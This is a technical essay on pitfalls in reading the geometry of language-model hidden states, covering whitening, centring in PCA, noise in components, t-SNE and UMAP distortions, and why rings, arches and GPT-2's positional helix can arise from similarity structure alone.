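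Whitening can erase everything that distinguishes tokens from one another. In the same example, the other two pairs also have a cosine of −0.5, because whitening turns any three tokens in a plane that don't lie on one line into an equilateral triangle.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, make a related criticism of this work and of a follow-up on hierarchies of concepts. The follow-up reported that categories such as kinds of animal form simplices, which generalize triangles to higher dimensions, and that certain concept vectors are orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues also found simplices for random, nonsensical categories. After whitening, even random unembeddings from an untrained model had the same geometry. They call the results trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

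This criticism weakens the evidence from near-right angles more than it weakens the method. Park and colleagues ran their experiments on LLaMA-2, whose smallest version has 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between random directions in that many dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.016, so causally separable concepts would be nearly at right angles by chance, and finding them there can't confirm the theory. High cosines between related concepts would be more informative, as would interventions that change one concept and leave another alone. GPT-2 has about 65 tokens per dimension, so whitening can't erase everything the way it does with three points in a plane. But it enlarges the directions in which unembeddings vary least, where much of the variation may be noise. A sensible control is to repeat any whitened comparison on a random table of the same size.

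### Comparing a token's input and output vectors

Guha measured the cosine between each token's embedding and its unembedding in several models that, unlike GPT-2, have separate tables for the two. The two vectors were largely orthogonal. Guha interprets this to mean that the network moves its states from an input space to a distinct output space as they pass through the layers.

The finding is plausible but less informative than it seems, since vectors from two unrelated tables would also be nearly orthogonal. There is little reason to expect a different result, because the direct path from embedding to unembedding mostly helps to predict which token follows the current one, and tokens rarely follow themselves. The shift argument also applies to the cosine, because adding the same vector to every unembedding in these models would change all the angles with the embeddings without affecting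 the predictions. Centring both tables first would make the result easier to interpret.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the cosine between a token's embedding and its output vector is 1. If a token's embedding skips all 12 blocks and goes straight to the unembedding, that same token nearly always gets the highest score. The blocks therefore have to move the state away from the current token before GPT-2 can predict a different one.

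Sharing a table may also affect the angles between tokens. Guha sorted several dozen models by the threshold described above and found two groups, one above 0.2 and one below 0.1. Nearly all the models in the high group use a shared table. Guha suggests that vectors in a table used for two purposes can't stay as close to right angles with each other as vectors in a table used for one. But a few models with shared tables are in the low group, and some with separate tables are in the high group. The high group also consists mostly of narrower models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sharing from that of size.

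## Fitting and reading a projection

A table of cosines between 1,000 hidden states has 499,500 entries, so researchers usually draw the states in two dimensions instead. PCA always gives the same components for the same data, apart from their signs, but the picture depends on which states the researcher includes and on whether they centre, rescale or average them. t-SNE and UMAP, nonlinear methods that many researchers prefer for pictures, have more settings and involve some randomness.

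### Centring and scaling

Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which states differ most from their mean. Uncentred PCA finds the direction $w$ with the largest average of $(x\cdot w)^2$, so the mean's distance from the origin also affects the result. Its components divide up the total second moment, which equals the total variance plus the squared length of the mean.

Skipping centring makes sense when zero has a meaning. For the vector that an attention layer or MLP adds to the residual stream, zero means the layer added nothing. Centring is the better default for comparing tokens within a layer, because their shared offset mostly obscures the differences between them.

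Scaling each row to length 1 leaves rogue dimensions in place, and standardising the columns leaves unusually long states in place. Centring the states and then scaling them to length 1 gives rows whose dot products are centred cosines. Scaling before centring gives different rows, so a description of the method should list the steps in order.

If $U$ is a matrix with unit-length rows, $UU^{\top}$ is the table of their pairwise cosines. In uncentred PCA on $U$, the scores on the first two components give the two-dimensional approximation to this table with the smallest total squared error. In GPT-2, the high average cosine accounts for a large part of the table, which makes the approximation less useful for studying angles.

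### How a high average cosine fills the first component

Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be hidden states scaled to length 1, with mean $m$ and average pairwise cosine $\bar c$. Uncentred PCA finds the eigenvectors of

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i u_i^{\top}$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ add up to 1, because every row has length 1, so each eigenvalue is already a share of the second moment. The largest one, $\lambda_1$, is the maximum of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i\cdot w)^2$ over all unit vectors $w$. It is therefore at least the value for any particular $w$, such as the direction of the mean, $w = m/\lVert m\rVert$. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

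$$\lambda_1 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i\cdot w)^2 \;\ge\; (m\cdot w)^2 = \lVert m\rVert^2$$

Expanding the squared length of the mean gives all the pairwise cosines, including each state's cosine of 1 with itself:

$$\lVert m\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} u_i\cdot u_j = \bar c + \frac{1-\bar c}{n} \;\ge\; \bar c$$

The first uncentred component's share of the second moment is at least the average pairwise cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer, so the first component there accounts for at least 88.5% of the second moment. The total variance around the mean, which measures how tokens differ, is at most the remaining 11.5%.

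Suppose a plot of that layer is captioned "two uncentred components explain 92%". If the first component holds 88.5% and lies along the mean, the second holds 3.5% out of the remaining 11.5%, or about 30% of the variation among the states. Readers need that 30% figure. A caption should always make clear whether its percentages refer to variance or to the second moment.

### Which rows to fit

The components describe the rows used in the fit, but the researcher can project other rows onto them. To compare a normal run of GPT-2 with one in which a layer is switched off, the researcher can fit the components on the normal run and project both runs onto them, which keeps the axes fixed. These axes may miss a change that moves the altered states in a new direction, so it is worth checking how much of the altered states' variance the components capture.

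Fitting on averages also gives different components from fitting on individual states. If each row is the average state of one layer, PCA finds the directions that separate layers, even if individual states vary far more in other directions. A researcher can instead fit on individual states and project only the averages, as in the worked case below. The variance shares then describe the individual states rather than the plotted averages.

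### Noise in the components

PCA chooses the direction in which the sample happens to vary most, so it overstates the variance of the leading component. Take $n$ rows of pure noise, independent in each of $p$ coordinates and with variance 1. Every true eigenvalue is 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, the sample eigenvalues spread out between roughly

$$\left(1-\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2$$

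when $n$ is at least $p$. With fewer rows than coordinates, the upper limit still holds and some eigenvalues are exactly 0.

| Rows of noise, 768 coordinates | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.2 | 0 | 1.85% |
| 1,000 | 3.52 | 0.015 | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.21% |
| 131,072 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.15% |

With 1,000 samples, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.5 times its true value and about 230 times the smallest. A steadily falling eigenvalue curve is therefore not evidence of structure. GPT-2's first component usually holds far more than 0.46% of the variance, so this noise is a bigger problem for later components and for plots made from a few sentences.

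Noise can also hide a real direction. With 1,000 rows in 768 dimensions, PCA can detect a single direction only if its variance is more than about 1.9 times that of the noise. At 3 times the noise variance, the estimated component has a cosine of only about 0.76 with the true direction.

All these figures assume that the rows are independent, but tokens from the same passage are not. For a property that varies between passages, such as topic, 131,072 states from 128 passages may provide little more information than 128 independent samples.

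### Held-out fits, resampling and shuffling

A held-out fit estimates the components on half the passages and measures the variance of the other half along them. In the 1,000-row noise example, the variance on the first component would fall from 3.5 to 1. The split has to be by passage, because if neighbouring tokens from one passage end up in both halves, the held-out half is too similar to the half used for fitting.

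The researcher can test how stable the directions are by drawing passages at random with replacement, refitting PCA, and taking the absolute cosine between the old and new versions of each component. For roughly normal data, the standard error of an eigenvalue is about $\lambda\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 12.5% of its value for 128 independent rows, so two components that explain 5.0% and 4.8% of the variance can easily swap places or mix between samples. The plane they span may still be stable, so low cosines for the individual components are not enough reason to dismiss the plot. The planes can be compared using the singular values of $V_a^{\top}V_b$, where the columns of $V_a$ and $V_b$ are the two components from each fit. These values are the cosines of the principal angles between the planes, and the planes agree if both are near 1.

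A researcher can use a permutation test to check whether a component is larger than chance would produce. One version shuffles each column of the matrix separately, which keeps every coordinate's mean and variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The researcher centres the data, repeats the shuffle many times and keeps the components whose eigenvalues exceed, say, 95% of the shuffled ones at the same rank.

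GPT-2's rogue dimensions complicate this test. A coordinate with a huge variance keeps that variance after the shuffle, so a component made of that one coordinate looks no larger than chance. The result is correct about correlations between coordinates, but it doesn't mean the component is noise. Unlike PCA itself, the test also depends on the choice of axes.

A claim that labelled groups separate on a component, such as singular and plural nouns on component 2, needs the same label-shuffling test as a cosine between concept vectors. The test should shuffle labels by word rather than by token, because all occurrences of "dogs" have the same label and similar states.

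### How many components to keep

A picture has room for two components, whatever the data need. *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape* (2022), a review of gene-activity data, points out that PCA is not very useful for pictures when the variance is spread over many components. The participation ratio puts a number on this spread:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

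The participation ratio (PR) is 20 if the variance is equal in 20 directions and zero elsewhere, and 1 if one direction holds all of the variance. For the four two-dimensional vectors worked by hand earlier, with eigenvalues 6 and 2/3, it is 1.22. The ratio also determines the chance level for cosines between concept vectors, since the standard deviation of those cosines is roughly $1/\sqrt{\text{PR}}$.

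The participation ratio has the same weakness as the first component. For uncentred unit vectors in GPT-2's last layer, one component has a share of at least 0.885, which keeps the ratio below $1/0.885^2 \approx 1.28$ however many dimensions distinguish the tokens. Small samples also lower the ratio. In 768 dimensions, 1,000 rows of pure noise give a ratio of about 434 instead of 768.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked two related measures of the whole spectrum in open models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. One was the effective rank, another count of how many dimensions the data occupy, and the other was the rate at which the eigenvalues decay. They found three geometric phases during pretraining. Since the measures did not simply rise or fall, a value from a finished model gives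 little information about how training produced it.

The number of components to keep for further analysis depends on the purpose. A rule such as "enough for 90% of the variance" could keep only a few rogue dimensions. It is safer to repeat the final measurement with different numbers of components and see whether the result changes.

### A worked case

Ning and colleagues recorded six vectors in each block: the output of the LayerNorm before attention, the attention output, the residual stream after that output is added, and the same three for the MLP. They call an output "pre-add" before it is added to the residual stream and "post-add" afterwards. They always used uncentred PCA but varied the other choices.

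| Picture | Vectors | Scaled to length 1 | Averaged before plotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression through the layers | All layers | Yes | Over passages, or over positions |
| Attention and MLP outputs, PCA | Pre-add, blocks 2 to 8 | Both with and without | Over passages |
| Attention and MLP outputs, UMAP | Pre-add, blocks 2 to 8 | UMAP used cosine distance | No |
| Effect of position | Post-add, blocks 2 to 8 | Both with and without | Over passages and layers |

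It is unclear which GPT-2 Ning and colleagues ran, and this affects how to read these pictures. Their ICLR 2026 blog post, like the paper, names GPT-2 large but numbers the blocks as in GPT-2 small. Blocks 2 to 8, which they describe as intermediate, are in the middle of GPT-2 small but would all be in the first quarter of GPT-2 large. The average cosine in the last layer is also different, at about 0.9 in small and 0.3 in large, so the guaranteed share of an uncentred first component there would be about 90% in small and 30% in large. The width of the hidden states that the code loads would show which model they used, since it is 768 in small and 1,280 in large.

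Ning and colleagues plotted the lengths of the hidden states directly, so their finding that the first state is unusually long doesn't depend on PCA. They ran ordinary text through each model, and also ran every vocabulary item by itself. On average, the states from these single items had the abnormal middle-layer lengths typical of massive activations, so Ning and colleagues left the first token out of most projections.

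They also gave LLaMA a long text of repeated "e" tokens. After the first token, the hidden states stayed short for about 100 tokens and then grew nearly as long as the first. In a PCA plot, the first state lay much closer to the last states than to the second. Two long vectors could look similar in such a plot simply because they are long, but the pattern persisted after scaling the states to length 1, so the late states do point in a similar direction to the first.

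The averaged points move steadily across the plot from early to late layers in both GPT-2 and LLaMA. This was visible only after scaling the hidden states to length 1, because the long states of the last layers otherwise dominated the plot.

Averaging made the layers look more distinct than individual states would. Suppose two layers have means 1 unit apart on a component, and individual states scatter around them with a standard deviation of 2. A cut halfway between the means would assign only 60% of states to the right layer. Averaging over 128 independent passages reduces the standard deviation to 0.18, and the same cut would assign 99.8% of the averages correctly. The plot therefore shows that the layers differ on average, but not that the layer of a typical state can be identified from that state alone.

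When states are scaled to unit length, averaged and not centred, part of the movement between layers may also come from a change in anisotropy. By the formula for $\lVert m\rVert^2$ above, the average state in GPT-2 small would lie about 0.68 from the origin in layer 8, where the average cosine is 0.46, and 0.94 from it in layer 12. Rescaling each layer's average to length 1 before plotting would remove this effect.

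Some progression is also unavoidable in a running sum like the residual stream, where even adding random vectors would produce a gradual drift.

In the pre-add plots, attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy separate regions. Ning and colleagues believed they were the first to report this. The separation appears with and without unit scaling, so it isn't only a difference in length. It also appears in the UMAP plot of individual outputs, so averaging didn't create it.

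If each module is one point and a straight line separates the attention layers from the MLPs, chance is an unlikely explanation. Blocks 2 to 8 contain seven of each, and there are 1,716 ways to divide 14 points into two groups of seven. Straight lines can produce at most 22 of those divisions, however the points are arranged, so a line would separate randomly labeled points only about 1% of the time.

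Because the outputs weren't centred, their separation may have a simpler explanation. In GPT-2, every attention layer and every MLP adds a learned bias vector that is the same for all tokens. If these biases differ between attention layers and MLPs, the outputs separate regardless of the text. Biases can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA's modules don't have them and their outputs still separate. But even without biases, a module's average output can be far from zero. Subtracting each module's average output and repeating the analysis would show whether anything else distinguishes attention layers from MLPs.

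Ning and colleagues averaged over both passages and layers, which removes nearly everything except the effect of position. They avoided UMAP for this analysis because it doesn't preserve geometric shapes. The result in GPT-2 was a helix, though how to interpret curves in PCA plots is a separate question.

### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

Both methods record which points are close in the full space, then look for a flat layout in which each point has similar neighbours. Neither produces axes, so directions on the map have no meaning.

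t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) works as follows.

1. For each point $i$, turn the distances $d_{ij}$ to all other points into probabilities, with near points getting most of the total:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

2. Choose $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that the effective number of neighbours equals a setting called the perplexity, often 30. Points in sparse regions get a larger $\sigma_i$.
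3. Average the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.
4. Place the points in the plane at starting positions $y_i$ and compute their similarities there, $q_{ij}$, in proportion to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$.
5. Move the points step by step to reduce $\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

The formula in step 4 compensates for the limited space in a two-dimensional map. In 768 dimensions, 769 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. *Studying hematopoiesis using single-cell technologies* (2017) describes the result as the crowding problem, in which clusters can't separate fully. The similarity in step 4 falls off slowly with distance, so moderately distant points can move far apart on the map with little penalty. The sum in step 5 heavily penalises separating points that are neighbours in the original space, but only lightly penalises placing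 non-neighbours close together.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts from a graph.

1. Find each point's $k$ nearest neighbours, 15 by default, under a chosen distance.
2. Give each neighbour a weight, where $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest one:

$$w_{j|i} = e^{-(d_{ij}-\rho_i)/\sigma_i}$$

3. Choose $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of each point add up to $\log_2 k$.
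4. Combine the two directions into one weight, $w_{j|i}+w_{i|j}-w_{j|i}w_{i|j}$.
5. Start from a rough layout, usually computed from the graph, then pull connected points together and push randomly chosen pairs apart. A setting called the minimum distance controls how tightly points can pack.

### Distances, sizes and settings

The formulas explain why cluster sizes on a UMAP map are unreliable. If all the neighbours of a cluster's points lie inside the cluster, multiplying every distance in it by 10 also multiplies $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ by 10, so every weight stays the same. UMAP therefore builds the same graph for a tight cluster and a diffuse one. t-SNE's adjustable $\sigma_i$ has nearly the same effect.

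Gaps between clusters are no more reliable. If no point in one cluster has a neighbour in another, the graph doesn't connect the clusters, whether they are 5 or 500 units apart. The starting layout and the random pushes then determine the gap on the map. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) notes that several researchers have warned against inferring distances between clusters from these maps. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) notes that the maps can also exaggerate differences between clusters, miss variation in density and suggest continuous paths that don't exist.

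A small number of neighbours, or a low perplexity, tends to break the data into islands, and a larger value tends to merge them. In hidden states from ordinary text, a common word such as "the" occurs thousands of times, so with 15 neighbours, all the neighbours of one occurrence may be other occurrences of the same word. An island of "the" then mainly reflects how often the word appears in the sample.

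With random initialisation, t-SNE can place the same clusters in different parts of the map on each run. Starting from the first two principal components makes the arrangement more repeatable and keeps some of the large-scale layout. Fixing the random seed also gives the same map every time, but it doesn't show whether other seeds would give a similar one.

### Rerunning the map

Ning and colleagues fitted each UMAP map on 100,000 randomly chosen vectors, then projected a separate random 500,000 onto it. A reviewer asked whether the resulting plots were stable. Repeated runs on GPT-2 consistently gave the same patterns. The split between attention and MLP outputs also appeared in every LLaMA run. However, in three of the six LLaMA maps they show, a few distant outliers squeezed the other points into a smaller area.

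Among the first 15 of LLaMA's 64 passages, two contained outliers. One had a single outlier among its 90,068 vectors, the MLP output at a full stop in a recipe. The other had 137, all from one attention layer and nearly all at a vertical bar used for formatting. The UMAP map placed the full stop's vector almost on top of those from the vertical bars, but its cosine similarity with one of them was only about 0.08. Points that nearly overlap on a UMAP map can therefore represent vectors that are nearly at right angles.

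The cause of the extreme outliers remained unknown. No vector was so close to zero that its direction was meaningless, since the shortest had a length of 0.87 and the median was 5.73. A day of adjusting the settings didn't remove the outliers, and fitting on 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 nearly always produced them. Ning and colleagues suggest that a few of the 5.8 million vectors might trigger the outliers whenever they are in the fitting sample. About 40 such vectors would fit the observations, because a sample of 100,000 would miss all of them half the time and a sample of 500,000 only about 3% of the time.

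These reruns are good evidence that the separation doesn't depend on a lucky start or sample. They wouldn't reveal an error common to every run, because all the runs used the same passages and distance measure. A classifier trained on the original vectors and tested on held-out passages would measure the separation without using a map.

### The dispute in single-cell biology

Biologists have argued about t-SNE and UMAP maps for longer than interpretability researchers have, and with better measurements. Single-cell genomics represents each cell as a vector of the activity of thousands of genes, and papers routinely show thousands of cells on one of these maps.

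Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared such maps with the original data. They found each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in both spaces and computed the Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is one minus the fraction of distinct neighbours that appear in both. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists share about 14 of 30 neighbours, which is poor but far better than chance in a dataset of thousands of cells.

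The map also preserved larger-scale relationships poorly. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance, and the rankings on the map correlated at most 0.4 with those in the original data. Within groups of nearby or equidistant cells, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance grew by a factor of 4 to 200. Changing the number of neighbours from 5 to 50 made groups of cells seem to exist in only one experimental condition, or made that difference disappear.

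They also found that when uniformly distributed points, which have no clusters, were placed on a map fitted to cells, the points took on a structure resembling those cells. Ning and colleagues also placed new vectors on fitted maps, but these came from the same source as the vectors used for the fit. Using the same vectors for both steps made no noticeable difference to their outliers.

One of Chari and Pachter's theoretical arguments is weaker. They cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to claim that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% requires at least 1,842 dimensions. The number matches $8\ln(10{,}000)/0.2^2$, which is enough dimensions for any 10,000 points, but some datasets need fewer. GPT-2 small's states have only 768 dimensions, so 768 are enough to preserve their distances exactly.

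The best-known demonstration in "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" is Picasso, a neural network that arranges cells into any chosen outline, such as an elephant. Chari and Pachter measured how well the elephant and maps made with t-SNE and UMAP preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them. The elephant did about as well as the other maps, which they took as evidence that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary.

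In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced those scores but objected that both measured only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and classes, using 10 neighbours per cell.

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Two-dimensional PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cells classified correctly from their neighbours on the map | Over 90% | Under 62% |
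| Original neighbours that are still neighbours on the map | Over 15%, but under 40% | Under 5% |

The two results in the table are compatible because a map can replace a cell's exact neighbours with other cells of the same type. t-SNE and UMAP also separated the cell types into much clearer clusters. This answers the elephant argument, because an arbitrary shape would not do so much better on neighbours.

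The labels are a weak point because the original studies produced them by clustering. Chari and Pachter note that common software uses the same neighbour graph for clustering and for drawing the map, so agreement between the two isn't independent evidence. To address this, Lause and colleagues used simulated data with known classes and got the same result. They also found that the islands on the maps were much more distinct than the classes in the original space. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor standard, but we would also expect it if the maps exaggerate separation.

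Researchers still disagree about which measure to use. *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention* (Herring and Lister, 2025) objects to judging maps by nearest neighbours at all. *RNA velocity unraveled* (2022) notes that adjusting the settings can slightly improve some measures of distortion, often while worsening others, and that PCA also distorts relationships in two dimensions. In December 2024, the statistician Rafael Irizarry urged biologists to stop including UMAP plots in their papers. Contributors to the forum thread *What is the current state of the beef against UMAP/tSNE* still found the maps useful for exploration but not for drawing conclusions.

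Chari and Pachter agree with Lause and colleagues that the maps distort distances, and neither group recommends calculating anything from map coordinates. They disagree about whether the maps are useful for forming hypotheses. Lause and colleagues, who think they are, have the better case, provided that someone then tests each hypothesis in the original space. Their two neighbour measures are easy to compute on a map of GPT-2 hidden states, and reporting them beside the plot would show how much of the local structure the map preserved.

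*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that a UMAP map of the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder should be a random mess if the descriptions of those directions already captured all the important structure. Because such maps look interesting, it concludes that the descriptions miss important structure. But UMAP can also produce clumps and strands from random points. A fair comparison would run UMAP with the same settings on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the learned directions, and measure whether the map of the learned directions keeps more neighbours together.

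## Judging circles, helices and curves in a plot

Plots of hidden states sometimes show the months in a ring, text positions along a helix, or layers along an arch. PCA produces waves whenever the similarity of two items depends only on how far apart they are, and two or three waves plotted against one another form a ring, a helix or an arch. A curve is therefore evidence about the model's mechanism only if it differs from the one that this similarity pattern alone would produce.

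### Twelve months on a ring

Suppose the cosine between the vectors of two months depends only on how many months apart they are, counted the short way round the year. The values below are invented.

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Write $c_s$ for the cosine at a separation of $s$ months, and put all the cosines in a table with 12 rows and 12 columns. Now take a wave that completes $k$ cycles a year, with the value $\cos(\theta j)$ for month $j$, where $\theta = 2\pi k/12$. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, for each month, a sum over all the others. The months $s$ steps before and after month $j$ have the same cosine with it, so together they contribute

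$$c_s\left[\cos(\theta (j+s)) + \cos(\theta (j-s))\right] = 2c_s\cos(\theta s)\,\cos(\theta j)$$

Every term is a multiple of $\cos(\theta j)$, so the product is the original wave times a constant. The wave is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_k = c_0 + 2\sum_{s=1}^{5} c_s\cos(\theta s) + c_6\cos(6\theta)$$

The same argument works for the sine, so each $k$ from 1 to 5 gives a pair of waves with the same eigenvalue. For states of length 1, the scores on the principal components are these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Centring removes only the constant wave, $k=0$.

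| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of components | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.83 | 1 | removed |
| 1 | 1.24 | 2 | 59.5% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 2 | 18.2% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 2 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 2 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 2 | 4.7% |
| 6 | 0.11 | 1 | 2.6% |

The first two components are a cosine and a sine with one cycle a year, so plotting one against the other gives a circle with the months in calendar order. The third component has two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle in a three-dimensional plot.

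The derivation doesn't use the meaning of the months, and Park (2024) obtains the corresponding result for physical systems on a regular grid in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*. The derivation does require that the similarity between two months depends only on how far apart they are, and the circle also requires that neighbouring months are more alike than distant ones. If months half a year apart were the most alike, the wave with two cycles per year could explain the most variance, and January and July would then land on the same point in the plot.

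### Curves from smoothness alone

In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus an independent random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived what PCA does to a walk of $n$ steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. The score on component $k$ at step $t$ follows $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, and the component's share of the variance is

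$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The predicted shares of variance are 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

The random walk's scores trace half a cosine wave on the first component and a full wave on the second. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the second score is a quadratic function of the first, so the usual scatter plot of the second component against the first shows a parabola. Plotting the third component against the second gives a curve that crosses itself and looks like a loop. The steps were random, so neither shape is evidence that the walk was directed.

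If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the path still gives an arch. The first component follows the drift, and the second rises and falls. The second can't be half a cosine wave, because scores on different components are always uncorrelated and a straight line has a correlation of 0.99 with half a cosine wave. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein therefore can't be exactly right when they say in a footnote that the components after the first behave as they would without drift.

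Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration of "phantom oscillations", in which signals that are smooth, or that are shifted copies of one brief signal, have oscillating principal components. For example, if a hundred neurons each fire in a single burst, one after another, none of them oscillates. But only moments close together share active neurons, so the similarity between two moments depends on how far apart they are, and the principal components are waves. Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar leading components, which makes it hard to infer what produced the data.

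Smoothing adds the same artefact to data that didn't have it. A researcher who averages hidden states over neighbouring positions before running PCA should expect waves even if the original states were unrelated.

### A token's path through the layers

The residual stream is a running sum, so a token's path through the layers could curve in a PCA plot for the same reason a random walk does. This is a testable inference from Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, who studied how a network's weights move during training rather than how hidden states move between layers.

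Treat GPT-2 small's starting vector and 12 block outputs as a walk of 13 points, with steps of equal length at right angles to one another. The shares then have an exact formula for any number of points $n$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{n^2-1}\cdot\frac{1}{4\sin^2(\pi k/2n)}$$

In a random walk of 12 steps (13 points), the first three principal components account for 61.5%, 15.6% and 7.1% of the variance, nearly the same shares as in a very long walk.

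Equal steps are unrealistic, because GPT-2's hidden states get longer with depth. Suppose instead that the length grows by a constant factor $g$ per block and that each block's addition is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The dot product of an earlier state $h_s$ and a later state $h_t$ is then the squared length of the earlier one, and their cosine is the ratio of their lengths:

$$\cos(h_s,h_t) = g^{-|s-t|}$$

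The cosine between two states depends only on how many layers apart they are. Scaling the states to length 1 puts the layers in the same situation as the months, except that the last layer doesn't connect back to the first. At GPT-2 XL's growth of about 4.5% per block, the formula predicts that the first component holds about 48% of the variance in the 37 states from layer 5 to layer 41, and the second about 19%. The plot should show a horseshoe with its ends bent inwards.

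A horseshoe with roughly these shares would be weak evidence that GPT-2 works in distinct stages, because unrelated additions of steadily growing size would also produce one. A departure from this shape would be more interesting. For example, if a late block cancelled an earlier addition, as happens to the first token in LLaMA2-7B, the path would turn back towards its earlier position.

The most direct check is to add up a token's 12 updates in random order. This keeps the updates and both endpoints but scrambles the layer order. If the reordered paths give the same arch with similar shares of variance, the arch comes from adding vectors, not from what particular layers do.

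### The helix in GPT-2's position embeddings

Notes on GPT-2 small's weights from December 2021 described the values in the position table, $P$, as roughly sinusoidal along the text, and pairs of coordinates as looking a little like Lissajous figures, the curves that appear when one wave is plotted against another. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran PCA on the table and found that three components hold about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small, and that the positions form a helix in those three dimensions.

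The helix was clear in every one of the nine GPT-2 models (four from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford) except GPT-2 XL, where it was weak. The Stanford helices were less smooth, had more loops and explained less of the variance. In OpenAI's models, points at the start of the text strayed from the helix. Leaving out the first 100 positions removed these stray points and raised the share of variance that three components explained, so the earliest positions seem to use partly different directions.

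Yedidia left out position 0 as an outlier and found another outlier at the last position, 1,023, but could not explain it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the last position's vector is probably undertrained, because GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens and so was never trained to predict a 1,025th.

Smoothness alone doesn't explain a helix with several turns. The first three principal components of a random walk trace half a wave, one wave and one and a half waves, each with less variance than the one before. A helix needs a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, and for it to turn more than once, this pair must carry more variance than slower waves. The cosine similarity between GPT-2's position vectors also rises and falls repeatedly as the distance between positions grows, whereas a random walk or an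 exponential decline would give a steady decrease. A single turn would be much weaker evidence of something beyond smoothness, because the second and third components of a random walk already form a loop.

Learned position tables don't always have this pattern. Among Meta's OPT models, the 350-million-parameter version has periodic similarities like GPT-2's, but the 125-million version and the larger ones don't. The helix is therefore a property of particular trained models, and neither their design nor their size guarantees it.

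It is still unknown why the position vectors form a helix. One suggestion is that a helix makes relative distance easy to compute. Moving 5 positions along it is the same rotation and shift from any starting point, so an attention head could look back a fixed distance with a single matrix. A straight line has this property too, but a long line would give the position vectors very different lengths, which would interfere with LayerNorm. Gibson (2025) found that these lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which is consistent with this explanation but not a test of it. The paper suggests that stable lengths help the model limit the effects of LayerNorm.

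The waves may also matter less than the plot suggests. Kamoda and colleagues split the attention scores in GPT-2 small's first block into six terms, which depend on the tokens, the positions or both. Of the two terms that depend only on position, one rises almost linearly with the position of the earlier token, and the other rises and falls in waves. Both favour nearby tokens. For a token at position 500, the softmax concentrated the attention from these two terms on nearby tokens and almost entirely suppressed the waves.

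This calculation uses only the weights. Kamoda and colleagues examined two heads in detail on real text. One attended as predicted, but the other mostly attended from each token to itself because the token terms outweighed the position terms.

An informal experiment on GPT-2 small altered the helix by replacing each position vector with the average over a group of 10 neighbours. The model still copied text from earlier in a prompt with almost unchanged confidence, and its performance began to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100. So at least for that task, the model doesn't need neighbouring positions to have different vectors.

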